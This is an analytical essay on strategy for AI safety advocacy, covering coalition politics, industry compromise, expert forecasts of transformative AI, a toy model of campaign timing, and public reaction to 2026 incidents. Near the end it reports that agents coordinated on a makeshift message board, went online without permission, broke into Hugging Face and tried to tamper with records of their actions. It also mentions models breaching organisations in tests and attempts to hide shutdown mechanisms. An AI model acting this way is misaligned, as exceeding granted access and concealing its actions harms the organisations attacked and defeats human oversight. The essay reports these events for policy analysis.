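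A movement that recruits mostly through unions and progressive groups could widen the partisan divide over AI safety. It would give Republicans a reason to see the issue as the Democrats' cause, even though many Republican voters want more regulation. If the movement also created an equally committed opposition, it could lose much of its influence, as the Senate votes on abortion suggest.

### The quiet alternative

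Leicht would put the money into narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young. He admires Encode, which combined its reputation as a youth group with work on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. A narrow group is harder for other causes to capture, and its mistakes do less harm to AI safety in general. Encode also sponsored both of Scott Wiener's California bills, so such a group can work on frontier safety too. But most artists' groups have no reason to care about frontier models, and they could settle as readily as the partners in a broad coalition. If safety donors funded them to take up the issue, opponents could call that support manufactured as well.

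For frontier safety itself, Leicht recommends that companies and advocates of regulation compromise early, before the public takes much notice. He thinks political donors on both sides could help by encouraging politicians to talk about other issues for a while. He admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him deeply, but he answers that elected representatives are entitled to work on a problem during their term, and that voters can judge the results afterwards.

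That answer has three weaknesses. Voters can judge a record only if somebody tells them about it, and the plan is to keep the subject out of campaigns. Some decisions may also be hard to reverse by the time people vote. And if Culpepper is right about quiet politics, companies benefit when the public pays little attention. Leicht replies that advocates of AI regulation have money, policy ideas and allies in Washington, unlike small charities fighting the tobacco industry. This is partly true, but the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that companies still did much to shape the technical clauses.

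The compromise also depends on the pressure he wants to avoid, as he half concedes when he warns companies that refusing a deal will invite populism. A company has a financial reason to accept a compromise if

cost of the compromise < (chance of a harsh law without it − chance of a harsh law with it) × cost of the harsh law

Suppose the compromise would cost the company $100 million and the harsh law $1 billion. If the harsh law has only a 5% chance of passing, the compromise can save the company at most an expected $50 million, so the company refuses. If a popular movement raises that chance to 30% and a deal would lower it to 10%, the compromise saves an expected $200 million and the company accepts.

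But a company has little reason to make the deal if the movement would keep fighting afterwards. If the chance fell only from 30% to 25%, the deal would again save the company $50 million, and the company would refuse. In California, Alastair Mactaggart could promise to withdraw his ballot measure, and he did. Nobody can make that promise for thousands of people who joined to stop frontier AI altogether. Advocates who want a compromise therefore need a movement that is strong enough to worry companies but willing to call off a campaign, which is difficult to build.

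Keeping quiet may no longer be possible in any case. After the midterms, donors would struggle to persuade politicians to change the subject.

### What the industry fears

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accuse safety advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called the advocates' public campaigns "propaganda".

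Leicht, who supports some regulation, makes a better case for the same worry. AI's benefits may be large but thinly spread, such as slightly faster economic growth or a drug that reaches patients two years early. Few of those patients would know that AI had helped them. But when a call centre closes, everyone who worked there believes they know why. People may also blame AI for job losses caused by an ordinary recession. A legislator who follows public feeling will therefore tend to count the harms and miss the benefits.

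This is a fair warning about bad rules, but it doesn't show that companies would accept good ones if the public stayed out. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, and its lobbyists backed a moratorium on state rules without federal rules to replace them. People haven't simply overlooked the downside of regulation either, since most people in Gallup's survey wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development.

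Leicht's argument should worry safety advocates at least as much as companies. A future catastrophe has no victims yet to write to their senators, just as a future medicine has no patients yet. He expects the most serious risks to be hard for the public to see until late, because things may go well until they suddenly go badly. A movement that followed public attention could win strict limits on data centres and children's chatbots but leave the most capable models almost unregulated.

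## Does a high expert probability of transformative AI change the answer?

Knowing that transformative AI will probably arrive one day does little to settle whether advocates should persuade the undecided majority or organise a committed minority. That choice depends more on whether the technology will arrive within the next few years, and most experts in the main surveys expect it later. Their estimates also differ by decades on the date and by tens of percentage points on the danger.

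### What experts expect

Whether transformative AI will arrive, when it will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe are separate questions, and experts are most confident about the first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a panel surveyed in April and May, the median AI expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

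If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and gives a one in four chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had a median of 2047. These are forecasts of what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as forecasting the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error in presenting answers to a question of this kind.

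On average, the panel's experts also gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. The industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI, probably falls between the two in importance.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same future, so the 56-year gap suggests that experts' forecasts depend on wording much as the public's opinions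 do.

Both surveys may put the date too late. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a published test put one model at 3.1 hours.

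*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI progress could speed up suddenly if AI systems did the research that improves AI, with each better system doing the next round faster. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete AI research projects that take people months. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

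Progress would accelerate only if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The available estimates suggest that it would. If they were correct and nothing else slowed research, full automation would raise the pace of progress tenfold within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues accept that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration.

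Estimates of catastrophe vary most. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round. The mean was 18.3%, and 26% of researchers gave 25% or more. But only 10% of those invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

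In a different study, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Both results can be true, because a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

Some current and former employees of the companies give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

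Academics disagree just as sharply. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Some alarming figures concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that did that much damage but killed nobody would qualify.

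### Where the public differs

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do and is less optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Among the public, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

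In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were already concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Advocates who want AI to become a higher priority may therefore gain more by explaining how soon transformative AI could come than how bad it could be, though nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment.

Experts are less united than the public on slowing down. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. By contrast, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view. A campaign can fairly cite researchers on the danger of AI, but it can't claim that they agree on slowing its development.

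### How time changes the choice

Suppose strategy A, a push by a committed minority, has a 30% chance of producing a law in two years. Strategy B, which first persuades the wider public, has a 60% chance of producing one in six years. Earlier technology campaigns took between less than one year and eight, so both periods are plausible, but all these numbers are invented. Transformative AI arrives with the same probability, *h*, every year, and a law that comes after it is worthless. A beats B when

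0.3(1 − h)<sup>2</sup> > 0.6(1 − h)<sup>6</sup>

which simplifies to (1 − h)<sup>4</sup> < 0.5. The left side is the chance that transformative AI does *not* arrive during the four extra years that B needs. So A is better only if transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within any four years, which means that *h* is above about 16%.

| Yearly probability of arrival | A succeeds in time | B succeeds in time | Forecast that roughly implies this probability |
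|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 53% | AGI, according to the forecasting panel's experts |
| 4% | 28% | 47% | Machines better at every task, according to AI Impacts |
| 8% | 25% | 36% | AI at least as important as electricity by 2040, according to the panel's experts |
| 16% | 21% | 21% | Even odds within four years |
| 33% | 13% | 5% | Williams's 70% chance of extinction within three years |

The conversions are rough. For example, the panel's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039, or a little under 2% a year. The last row treats Williams's figure as a minimum for the chance that AI arrives, since AI would have to arrive before it could kill everyone.

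By these conversions, the surveyed experts' forecasts favour B. An exception is a small online survey of 103 researchers in October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The median forecast for AGI was three to five years away, which is close to the break-even point. But 22% of those researchers thought AGI already existed, so they were evidently using a looser standard.

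A campaigner who is unsure which forecast is right should also lean towards B. If the yearly probability is 33%, A is better by only 8 percentage points, because both strategies usually fail. If it is 2%, B is better by 24 points. The campaigner would therefore need to be about 75% sure of the higher figure to choose A.

The quality of the law can reverse these results. If A's law would do only half as much good as B's, perhaps because its authors wrote it in a hurry, A is better only when *h* is above about 29%. If A's law would do twice as much good, perhaps because specialists drafted it, A is better at any *h* above zero.

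Campaigners could also try both in turn. With *h* at 5%, starting with A and moving to B if it fails gives a 55% chance of a law in time, compared with 52% in the opposite order and 44% for B alone. These figures assume that a failed first attempt doesn't reduce the second's chance of success. If failing with A cut B's chance from 60% to below 54%, starting with B would be better. The choice therefore depends more on the old question of whether a bad first attempt makes people harder to persuade than on small differences between expert forecasts.

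### When disaster seems likely anyway

The probability of catastrophe does not appear in the formula. If both laws would remove the same share of the danger, a greater danger makes both more valuable and leaves the comparison unchanged. But the probability does matter when a strategy could backfire.

Suppose a loud campaign has a 20% chance of producing a law that halves the risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance of producing a clumsy law that adds ten percentage points to the risk, perhaps by leading companies to use their most capable models in secret. On average, the campaign adds three points of risk and removes one point if the starting risk is 10%, or eight points if it is 80%. It therefore lowers the expected risk only for someone who puts the starting risk above 30%.

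People who expect disaster by default can therefore reasonably support a strategy that others would reject as reckless. Leicht, who warns that public attention makes policy volatile, concedes that people who find the odds of doom unbearably high will accept unreliable progress. But roughly three quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave figures below 25%, and if these invented numbers were right, those researchers should oppose the campaign.

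The most pessimistic group can act even if everyone else thinks it is making a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the group that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. So a group with a very high estimate of the risk has some reason to check its plan with people who share its aims but not its estimate.

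### Having the plan ready

*Our current big stupid* argues that advocates should prepare for a sudden change in public opinion. It predicts that before transformative AI arrives, perhaps as people lose their jobs, 40% of the population will realise that AI could take over. Governments might then agree to measures that now seem impossible, such as controlling the manufacture of AI chips as strictly as uranium enrichment. To do that, they would need a plan, prepared in advance, for which factories and suppliers to control.

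The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists keep proposals ready for years and attach them to a problem when it suddenly gets attention, and the opportunity soon passes. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because officials already had a list of powers they wanted. Legislators had little time to examine the bill, which is a danger of passing prepared proposals this way.

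Far more than 40% of Americans are concerned about human survival, so by that measure the essay's 40% already exists. But the people imagined in the essay were as frightened as its author. In October only 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH, and few of them act as if they believe it.

Commenters on the essay raised two objections. One commenter feared that AI would divide the political parties once it became prominent, as Covid precautions did. Another said that any policy could only delay dangerous AI, so effort should go into making AI safe. The second objection is weaker, because a delay is still worth having if safety researchers use the time well.

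Chan and colleagues supply part of such a plan. They want governments to make companies report how much of their research AI does, to prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, and to develop ways to check that other countries keep to an agreement. They argue that officials must prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Developing the measures requires a few well-informed people more than a large movement, but a government may not adopt them without public pressure.

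### Did the incidents of 2026 do the persuading?

Some advocates expect a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, to persuade people faster than any campaign. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a good test of this idea. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

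Opinion moved very little. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With about 1,300 respondents, that rise could be due to chance. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in September as in February. The sharp rise in opposition to local data centres came earlier, since the survey that found it ended on 19 July, before OpenAI's role in the breach was known.

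One reason may be that few people heard about the attack. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups did not know of it. It also had no victims the public could picture, as the death of Molly Russell did in Britain. By 20 September, however, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. More people seem to have heard the warnings from people in the industry than heard about the attack.

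Congress did little with the opportunity. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act within days of the breach, but they had published its draft in early June. A second, bipartisan bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit an AI system that had escaped control, according to the Russian agency АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026). It would have applied if there were at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in damage or attempts by a model to hide shutdown mechanisms. Neither bill had become law by December. The House was in recess when alarm peaked in September and did not return until November.

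The White House acted sooner, though without a law. On 29 September President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", signed an accord with six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't punish a company for ignoring it. It came 11 weeks after the breach, but also after a month of industry warnings and five weeks before an election, so it can't be attributed to the breach alone. A voluntary accord is an easy way for a president to calm public worry, and it could weaken demand for a law if voters think the problem is solved.

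### Employees as a committed minority

The warnings came from a very small group. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that many of his colleagues and other researchers then expressed similar views. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

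AI researchers' influence comes from their jobs rather than their votes. Greg Brockman, for example, abandoned a political donation because OpenAI employees objected. The leading companies have only thousands of researchers and compete to keep them. Employees also know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, and a researcher who gives up a well-paid job is hard to dismiss as a hired protester. Signing a letter requires less sacrifice, so it reveals less about how much someone would give up.

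The letter has not yet led to a law or a binding agreement to slow down, but companies have offered smaller concessions. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Pressure from employees may have contributed, but both men had other reasons, including the prospect of stricter rules.

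Employees' influence may not last. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI under no more than broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. A company that needs fewer researchers is hurt less by a resignation or a strike. Employees who want binding limits therefore have a reason to press for them soon, even if they expect transformative AI to take another decade.
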